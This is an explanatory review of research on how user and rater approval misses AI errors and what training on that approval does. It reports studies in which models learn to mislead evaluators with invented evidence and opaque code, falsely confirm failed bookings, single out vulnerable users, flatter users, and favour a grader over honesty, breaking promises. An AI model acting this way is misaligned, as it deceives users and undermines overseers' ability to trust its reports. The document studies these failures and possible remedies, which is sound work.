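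Like people, the four open models that Hou and colleagues used as judges favoured answers that cited diverse sources, but they did not significantly penalise the mismatched references that people disliked. Three of the four favoured longer answers on ResearchQA, while Skywork, the only one trained as a reward model, did not. Scrambling the titles of references or changing their years did make the judges less likely to choose an answer. Wrong years in the past had a larger effect than years in the future, even though future years are plainly impossible. Unlike the human raters, the judges had no access to the sources, so they could not check whether a source supported a claim.

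Language models were also poor substitutes for the SciArena researchers. OpenAI's o3, the best of the model judges that Zhao and colleagues tested, picked the same answer as the researcher 65.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When a second researcher from a similar field judged a sample of the comparisons, the two researchers agreed 82% of the time. All the model judges in these studies are at least a year old, and current models may well do better, particularly if they can open the sources.

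### When it is reasonable to prefer the confident answer

Preferring a surface feature can be a sensible way to guess when that feature usually accompanies the right answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that models judging answers about images tended to choose the more informative answer, even if it was wrong. In the original test data, the more informative answer was wrong in only 32% of cases, so the bias was hidden and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the 32% to 50%, the judges did little better than chance.

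Confidence may work the same way. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models' answers were wrong 64.0% of the time when they contained a hedge and 40.2% of the time when they did not. Suppose a rater who knows nothing about the subject compares a hedged answer with an unhedged one, and exactly one is right. If those rates apply independently to each answer, the unhedged answer is right about 73% of the time, so the rater does best by choosing it.

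Hedging is a weak cue overall, because 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge either. Someone choosing between a random right answer and a random wrong one by wording alone would pick the right one only about 56% of the time.

A correlation between confidence and votes therefore cannot show that raters are irrational, or even that confident wording caused them to choose an answer. They may have recognised that the answer was right, or made a reasonable guess from its tone. Even a reasonable guess can produce misleading feedback, though. When both answers are wrong, a rater who goes by tone will still choose the confident one, even though the hedged one at least warns the reader.

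## What happens when models are trained or judged on user approval

Raters who cannot check an answer tend to reward how well it reads. In theory, training a model on their choices should produce more answers that read well, whether or not they are right. Two research teams have tested this by training models on human or simulated approval. A third team has examined one of OpenAI's training runs, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published evidence about user ratings of their own products.

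### Answers that became more convincing but no more accurate

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small models with RLHF and had people judge their work before and after the training. In the reading comprehension task, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, it chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, a coding model of the same size wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average.

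For reading, the researchers used two reward models. The "task-specific" one was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the "general" one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This rule correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

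Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers, with the passage on the screen and three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. No evaluator knew which version of the model had produced an answer or saw the same question twice.

Freelancers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. The students' pay also depended on their stated confidence. At full confidence, they earned $9 if correct and $1 if incorrect. At 75%, they earned $4 if correct and $2 if incorrect, and "unsure" earned $2. A student with probability p of being right could expect 1 + 8p dollars at full confidence and 2 + 2p at 75%, so claiming certainty paid better whenever p was above one in six. The stated confidence is therefore hard to interpret,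 as Wen and colleagues warn, but both groups had a financial reason to get the verdict right.

Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it changed the verdicts a good deal:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Incorrect verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
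| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The catch rates are upper limits, because an "unsure" verdict counted as a rejection. They fell from 59% to 35% with the first reward and from 53% to 30% with the second. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than random guessing, even though they had the passage.

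The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions from both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

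The untrained reading model's errors were often easy to spot because it argued for one answer and then drifted into defending the other, or invented irrelevant evidence. The trained model argued consistently for one answer and invented more convincing evidence. On a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics, and an evaluator approved the answer because of those statistics. It also cited real fragments of the passage that seemed to support its answer, which could mislead even someone who looked them up.

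The trained programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list, so the remaining errors were harder to find. The same would happen if a developer fixed only what users complained about.

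Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and tested them on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and wrong outputs misled people far less. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than RLHF itself, caused the damage. On the reading task, though, part of the difference arose because the correctness reward ignored the models' arguments. The arguments stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often answered "unsure".

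### What the reward models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found two serious problems with the reading task. First, the reward models scored arguments about a story without being given the story, so they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one.

Second, the training code cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens before the model saw it. The forum version of the critique reports that GPT-4o judged the shortened text insufficient to answer the question in 88.6% of training examples. In those cases the model could at best make an informed guess, and its reward did not depend on whether the guess was right. When the critics repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

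The critics write that Wen and colleagues' paper does not mention any of this. An appendix does list the reward models' inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the inputs of the model being trained, which did see part of it. Readers could therefore hardly have worked out what was missing.

Chandna and colleagues then retrained with the general reward, giving both the model and the reward model the full story. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. When they removed the story again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not decline as the reward rose. Access to the story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy. The newer model or the new instructions explain why accuracy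 no longer fell, but Chandna and colleagues did not test which.

Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version that they had deliberately made the reward flawed, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They had not told the models to deceive or directly rewarded deception. They also noted that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, although 5,000 tokens is short for current models.

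The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produced the effect in the reading task. Competent developers give their raters and reward models the source material when they have it. The design also made it very hard for accuracy to improve, so the lack of improvement is not informative. (The model trained on true correctness did improve at reading. If its passages were also cut short, the fragments must have been of some use.)

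The human evaluators' verdicts still matter. A judge that could not see the evidence rewarded the model, and the resulting arguments then fooled people who could see it. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is much like that judge, because they have no source to check the answer against. The experiment therefore resembles training on user ratings more closely than training on ratings from people who can check the evidence. The critics also ran no human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing their model's wrong answers were, and a model that is right more often can still be harder to catch when it is wrong.

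The programming result is now the stronger of the two. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. But the reward calculation still had all the information needed to run its two tests, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the effect. The main weakness is that there were only ten evaluators, and the increase in their mistakes was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

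### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models played the users, because repeatedly releasing a possibly harmful model to real people would have been costly and hard to justify. In each round, the model talked to these simulated users, and the researchers trained it towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones.

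In the setting closest to a missed error, a simulated user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool failed, but the user could not see that. Users tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned instead to claim that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if it had never tried, or discourage the trip by asking, for example, whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

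The simulated users could not catch the false confirmation during the conversation, so honesty received a lower rating than the falsehood. Lang and colleagues' example of a hidden installation failure creates the same incentive, but here a trained language model responded to it.

Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false confirmations in the booking task, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. This failure is harder to recognise, because a traveller who gives up on a trip never finds out that the booking tool was broken. Adding ordinary safety data did not help much either, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data.

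In another setting, some simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the assistant learned to identify these users from their descriptions and gave the others appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues did not test whether this extends to facts, but a model might learn to answer carefully when a question seems to come from an expert and guess when it seems to come from a novice. Complaints would then understate the model's errors, because the users most able to notice errors would get the best answers.

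The experiment shows what a model can learn from a given pattern of ratings, but not how often real users rate that way. The researchers decided that users would dislike hearing about a failed booking. A real traveller might prefer to know, and would otherwise find out at the airport. By then, the thumbs-up might already be in the training data. The false confirmation also differs from most factual errors, because the tool's error message was in the assistant's input. An assistant that gives the wrong date for a treaty usually has no such message. The result therefore applies most directly to assistants that carry out tasks and report on their own work.

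### A training run that increased attention to the grader

Training may also teach a model to work out what any grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Runs like this use automated graders, such as tests for computer code.

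A model that aims for the grader's approval is hard to tell apart from one that does what its developers intend, because both behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained one copy of each model version on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals in which the grader preferred one thing and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Any difference in behaviour between the two copies shows which party's preference has more influence.

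Later versions chose the grader's preferred style more often on trivial coding questions, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. This increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. Choices between the other parties' preferences changed comparatively little.

The researchers also ran a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

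| | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

Changing what the documents said about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

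This study suggests that long training can produce a general habit of serving the grader. If so, replacing the automated grader with people who miss errors could lead the model to produce whatever those people accept, including convincing mistakes. This is an inference, since no users rated anything here and none of the tests measured factual accuracy. In the study, the late version often followed the grader against users' stated wishes, so a model with this habit would try to satisfy users only to the extent that their approval was the reward.

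### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found such ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

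Before the release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

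This is the clearest public case of user approval misleading a developer about a real product. But OpenAI published no comparison between models trained with and without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change that reward produced.

The case also concerns agreeableness rather than factual error. Sycophancy and missed errors often overlap, as when a user states a false belief and the assistant confirms it. But people like flattery itself, even if they recognise it, whereas a wrong date earns a better rating only if the answer containing it reads better. Thumbs ratings should therefore push a model towards flattery more strongly than towards false facts.

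False facts, however, would probably be harder to discover than excessive praise, which anyone who opened ChatGPT that weekend could have noticed. If an update made the model invent more publication dates, neither the A/B test nor two days of monitoring user feedback would be likely to reveal it, because users would have to know the right dates to notice the errors.

### Thumbs ratings of conversations with Claude

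*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings in a much larger set of conversations. The four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs about reality, make moral judgements for the user, or take over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner. Severe potential for distorting beliefs was the most common of the three severe forms, found in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

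The ratings came from more than 500,000 other conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief again had an above-average share of thumbs-up. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values or adopted moral judgements that were not really theirs. Sharma and colleagues explain that the signs of these two harms often included regret, whereas most users who had adopted a false belief did not know it.

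This comparison is the closest that published ratings of a real product come to measuring missed errors, but it is partly circular. A language model identified false beliefs from what users wrote, including remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". Users who write such remarks are likely to press thumbs-up, while those who write that they regret following Claude's advice are likely to press thumbs-down. Some of the contrast in ratings therefore comes from how the researchers found the conversations.

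The ratings also cover whole conversations, come only from people who chose to give one, and don't measure how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. As with GPT-4o, most of the problem was agreement. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by endorsing what the user already thought, and it rarely invented things outright. Someone who believes that colleagues are spying on them may badly want to hear "yes", whereas someone who asks for the boiling point of a solvent would presumably be just as happy with the correct figure as with a wrong one.

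Developers can weaken the effect by not training directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to select among the answers. The selected answers contained about as many disempowering replies as a random selection. The reward model therefore did not show the strong preference for disempowering replies that the raw ratings would suggest, but it did not make them less common.

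### What contented but misinformed users add to the figures

An invented example illustrates the effect on a developer's figures. Two versions of an assistant each receive one question from each of 100 users, and both answer 80 of the questions correctly. On the other 20, the cautious version responds "I don't know", while the other version guesses and is right 30% of the time. Users catch 20% of the wrong guesses.

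Suppose that every user who sees nothing wrong with an answer is satisfied, and that 30% of those who get an honest "I don't know" are satisfied too. Suppose also that dissatisfied users are five times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating, and that 60% of satisfied users come back the following week, compared with 40% of dissatisfied users.

| Per 100 users | Cautious version | Guessing version |
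|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 86 |
| Wrong answers that users catch | 0 | 2.8 |
| Wrong answers that users miss | 0 | 11.2 |
| Satisfied users | 86 | 97.2 |
| Thumbs-up as a share of all ratings | 55% | 87% |
| Users who return the next week | 57.2 | 59.4 |

A satisfaction score, whether from thumbs or a survey, records how users felt before they could act on the answer. Here it counts the 11.2 misinformed users as successes. It also counts a user who catches an invented answer the same as one who is disappointed by "I don't know". So even if users caught every wrong guess, the cautious version would not come out ahead, because 86 users would be satisfied with each version.

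A return rate covers a longer period, so it can reflect errors that people discover later. Suppose that only 20% of users come back after finding out they were misled. The guessing version would then lose its lead in the example only if users discovered at least half of the missed errors within the week. That might happen with train times or cooking instructions, but probably not with a summary of a book the user will never read.

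Return visits are also an ambiguous sign of approval. An error can add a visit, because a programmer whose code fails may come back to have it repaired. A user whose problem is solved may have no reason to return.

An A/B test is only as good as the measure it compares. Random assignment lets the developer attribute a difference between the groups to the versions they used. With 100,000 users in each group, the difference of 2.2 points in return visits would be about ten times its standard error. The developer could be almost certain that the guessing version brings people back more often, but would not know why. To find out, the developer would have to check the answers in both groups for accuracy, much as OpenAI later checked for sycophancy in its early A/B tests of GPT-5.

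The result depends on the invented numbers, especially the share of users who are satisfied with "I don't know". If that share were 86%, both versions would satisfy the same number of users.

### What developers have disclosed about using these signals

In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said its rewards come from many sources and reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules and liked by users. Before a release, it runs small A/B tests that compare thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

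The same account also covers factual errors, which attracted less notice than the flattery. Until then, OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and the results did not directly block a release. The company promised that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could stop a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let volunteers try some models early. Volunteers can report a change in tone, but they will miss subtle factual errors for the same reasons as other users.

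OpenAI has kept using signals from users since then, in training GPT-5's router and in choosing test conversations for GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic has disclosed less about thumbs ratings. Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback is still central to training AI assistants in general, alongside synthetic data based on developers' written principles. They warn that using thumbs ratings to train reward models could create bad incentives, but do not say whether Anthropic does this.

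Neither company's account gives the weight of user approval relative to checked correctness, and the effect of missed errors depends heavily on that weight. On the 20 questions in the example that neither version could answer reliably, guessing satisfies 86% of users and admitting ignorance satisfies 30%. Suppose the developer combines this approval with an accuracy score of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Guessing earns the higher reward unless accuracy makes up more than about 58% of the total weight.

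## Trials of ways to catch more errors and correct the feedback

A useful remedy has to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, not just make them more suspicious of both. Showing people the true answers and paying them for accuracy helped somewhat with this in the laboratory, but users of an assistant rarely get either. Researchers have also tested AI help, warnings and search results, and one team has tried collecting ratings after the rater knows how things turned out.

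### AI help for the person checking

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI help. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items with known answers. For some items, people judged whether an AI had been deceptive in a conversation or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Others were factual questions, logic puzzles or statements about different cultures. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and models often fail.

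Three people judged each item in each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the group's. In the first, people worked alone. In the second, they saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order, each with a short reason. In the third, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions, filled in its high-confidence answers and left the other questions to the person.

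People working alone were right on 62.5% of the items, compared with 61.7% for people who saw candidate answers and 64.5% for people who got smaller questions, so on average the help made little difference. The results differed by whether the model, answering by itself, had been right. On items that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy was 36.7% for people working alone and 20.6% for people who saw candidate answers. On items that Gemini got wrong, it was 36.2% for people working alone and 21.8% for people who got smaller questions. On items that the models got right, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with candidate answers and 11.5 points higher with smaller questions.

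The averages hide this because the gains and losses nearly cancel out. These are the approximate numbers per 1,000 items, calculated from the published percentages:

| Per 1,000 items | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 347 | 366 |
| – people right alone | 127 | 132 |
| – people right with help | 71 | 80 |
| Model right | 653 | 634 |
| – people right alone | 498 | 493 |
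| – people right with help | 546 | 565 |

With candidate answers, people got 48 more items right where Sonnet was right and 56 fewer where it was wrong. If the developer has only the human verdicts, the two changes matter about equally. But if people are there to catch the model's errors, the 56 lost corrections matter much more, because Sonnet got the other 48 items right without human help.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish what effect the help had. They ran the conditions as separate online studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so the people who got help may have differed from those who worked alone. However, a less able group would probably have done worse on both kinds of item. The groups that got help did worse where the model was wrong but better where it was right, as would happen if people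 followed the model.

The split also relies on answers that the models gave alone, which sometimes differed from what people saw. On the factual and cultural questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping. This may partly explain why candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions. On a set of questions about bias and fairness, by contrast, accuracy rose by more than 30 points with either kind of help.

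The researchers' software at first discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers to the cultural questions because of their formatting, but almost none of the answers from people who got smaller questions. Once the researchers fixed this, most of the apparent benefit of giving people smaller questions disappeared for the cultural questions.

Offering alternatives did little to help people spot a wrong suggestion. In the deception tasks, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so either Sonnet's reasons persuaded them or the wrong answer was tempting anyway. In one item, a trading program had bought shares after insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to a manager. The correct label was "not deceptive", and all three people working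 alone chose it. Sonnet's list included the argument that the program was trying to obscure the real basis for the trade in its report. All three people who saw the list called the report deceptive, although they were less sure than the people working alone.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

AI help may do less harm if it gives people something to check instead of a conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid raters judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups of about 72 people. Their main results cover 280 sentences on which the checker's confidence was 62% or lower.

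When people saw only search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the checker's hidden verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% for people working alone. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the verdict was right but significantly reduced it where the verdict was wrong, so people did no better overall than without help.

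The same experiment tested whether showing the checker's confidence protects people from its errors. Raters who saw the verdict with its confidence score did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences the checker got wrong. The scores on these sentences were all low, but many raters apparently followed the checker anyway. Jain and colleagues note that doubt expressed in words may work better than a number, but they did not test this. These raters were paid to check someone else's answers, and a user who has asked a question might be readier to look elsewhere after seeing "low confidence" beside the answer.

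In a later round with more practised raters from the same pool, quoted evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy. Unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first round. Practice may therefore have helped more than any of the AI assistance, although the raters who kept taking part may also have been the better ones.

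*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar imbalance on 122 items the AI was unsure about. Seeing the AI's two best candidate answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the items the AI got right. On the items it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. People missed small but important errors when they read a long record of the steps. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

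### Critic models

A critic model reads an answer and writes comments on what is wrong with it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw such comments. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

For *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so that the location of each error was known. CriticGPT, a model that reviews code, caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. But it also invented bugs more often. When people edited CriticGPT's comments, their reviews were about as thorough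 as its own and contained fewer invented problems. People with this help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit.

The team also ran the critic on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Most of this data was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer together with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

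The contrast suggests that an ordinary second review misses some errors in training data. It does not show that critiques quadruple the catch rate, because the critic had chosen suspicious answers for the first group and some contractors may have accepted false criticisms.

McAleese and colleagues did not train an assistant on the corrected ratings, so they could not show that doing so would reduce its errors. They also warn that critics may remove some human biases while adding new ones, and that consistent biases may do more damage in training. Today's critics are far more capable than a model from 2024, but Shi's results suggest it is still worth measuring what people do when the critic is wrong.

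### Warnings and search results for ordinary users

The simplest way to help users catch errors is to tell them that the assistant can make mistakes. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 people GPT-3.5's answers to 18 questions. Six answers were true, six contained subtle falsehoods and six contained glaring ones. For example, the sun looked white from space in the true version of one answer, pale violet in the subtle version and neon green in the glaring one. For about half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

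The warning raised the share of subtle falsehoods that people recognised from 25.3% to 31.8%, and the share of glaring ones from 48.4% to 57.4%. People still missed about two-thirds of the subtle falsehoods. They rated the true answers as equally accurate with and without the warning.

The effect may be smaller in everyday use. Two-thirds of these answers were false, the study took about 16 minutes, and participants had to rate the accuracy of every answer. A user who has seen the same line under hundreds of mostly correct answers may well stop noticing it.

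Nahar and colleagues also let participants press "like" or "dislike" before rating accuracy. The warning increased dislikes of false answers but not of true ones, which made the feedback slightly more informative. The warning did not reduce likes. Across both groups, people liked 52% of the subtly false answers and disliked only 28% of them.

They also disliked 10% of the true answers. If 5% of an assistant's answers were subtly false and people reacted the same way, only about one dislike in eight would be for a false answer.

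Search results give users something to check an answer against. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people each rated the accuracy of nine answers on a scale from 1 to 5. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to search the web themselves.

| Average accuracy rating | Answer only | Results shown | Own search |
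|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Subtly false answers | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Glaringly false answers | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered the ratings of false answers without lowering those of true ones, so they improved people's judgement rather than just making them more suspicious. People who searched for themselves also became surer of the true answers. But the subtly false answers still scored above the midpoint of the scale. The researchers report only average ratings, so we don't know how much the catch rate changed, if at all.

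These were favourable conditions for searching, because about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer and people in the third group had no choice about whether to search. In the video study, people rarely checked a source that was one click away, and in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, web research made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

People who had search results also rated the assistant lower overall, at about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55 for those who saw only the answers. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people liked it less because they found out about its errors, and perhaps because they had more to read. A developer who ran an A/B test and chose the version with the higher satisfaction score would therefore have dropped the search results, which helped people judge its answers. The drop in ratings would probably be smaller for an assistant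 that was usually right, since two-thirds of the answers in this experiment were false.

### Ratings given after the outcome

Another approach is to ask users for their ratings later, without trying to change the users themselves. *RLHS* tested this with assistants that advise shoppers. The shopper could not see each product's features and had to rely on the assistant, which could. The researchers trained one version of Llama 3 on ratings that a simulated shopper gave right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the shopper had bought something and learned whether it met their requirements. An assistant that invents a feature can get a good rating right after the conversation, but a shopper who rates it later has already found out that the feature is missing.

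Then 200 people each shopped with one of the two versions. They rated that version before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirements, and they could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the choice | 64% | 23% |

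The first row shows perhaps the clearest experimental example of missed errors distorting a satisfaction score. People rated the two assistants almost equally, although one misled them far more often. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one.

The benefit also extended beyond shopping. On standard hallucination tests, the model trained on later ratings averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings.

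The task suited the method because the researchers knew every product's true features and could work out the outcome, which shoppers learned within minutes. For a question about tax or an illness, the outcome may take months to appear and have several possible causes. Participants who bought nothing also received no further information, so if a false statement had put them off a suitable product, they would never have found out.

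### Signals that do not depend on the user

A developer can also have experts check a random sample of all answers, which can reveal errors that no user reported. If the experts find 50 errors in 1,000 answers, and users had reported five of those, then users are reporting about 10% of the errors that experts can find. With such small numbers, the true share could easily be anywhere from 3% to 22%. When errors are rarer, experts must read more answers to narrow that range.

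Experts miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. At those rates, experts reviewing 1,000 assessments, 100 of them wrong, would catch 44 of the errors and object to 90 correct assessments.

Noticing an error also had little effect on the experts' feedback. They had scored the videos themselves and could revise their scores after seeing the AI's assessment. They revised 21% of their scores when the assessment contained a planted error and 17% when it was correct, so the revised scores alone would have given a developer little sign that the experts had noticed any errors.

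Automated fact-checking is cheaper and can cover far more answers. Jain's fact-checker judged 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for unaided raters in the first round. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people were shown the checker's evidence and their majority verdict was used for the sentences where it was unsure. But the published figures imply that about 125 of the checker's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences that people did not see under this arrangement, because its confidence was above 62%.

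If a developer used such a checker as a reward, an assistant might learn to make the kinds of false statements that the checker confidently accepts. Jain and colleagues measured the quality of the verdicts but did not train an assistant on them. The closest evidence from training comes from Wen and colleagues, whose models became more accurate and misled people less when they were rewarded for being correct. That reward was based on reference answers and full sets of program tests, which are more reliable than a fact-checker reading the web.

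Scoring that gives credit for admitting ignorance would reduce the pressure to guess. But Kalai and colleagues tried such scoring only on existing models, so their test does not show how much less a model trained with this scoring would guess.

### Estimating missed errors by planting some

None of these methods finds every error, but a developer can estimate how many remain, for example by planting known errors in the answers that reviewers check. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors and also find 60 real ones. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the 60 are 30% of the total, so there are about 60/0.3 = 200 real errors, and the reviewers have missed about 140.

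Chance alone makes this estimate rough. With 30 out of 100 caught, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 22% and 40%, which puts the total at about 150 to 275. The 60 must also be confirmed errors, because false alarms would inflate the estimate.

A larger problem is that planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. If reviewers catch 30% of the planted errors but only 15% of the real ones, an estimate based on the planted errors will be half the real total. The bugs that contractors planted for CriticGPT were harder for people to find than a set of ChatGPT's own bugs. But a person had already caught every bug in that second set, so those bugs were probably easier to find than ChatGPT's bugs in general. Neither set shows how often people catch the natural errors that nobody has found yet.

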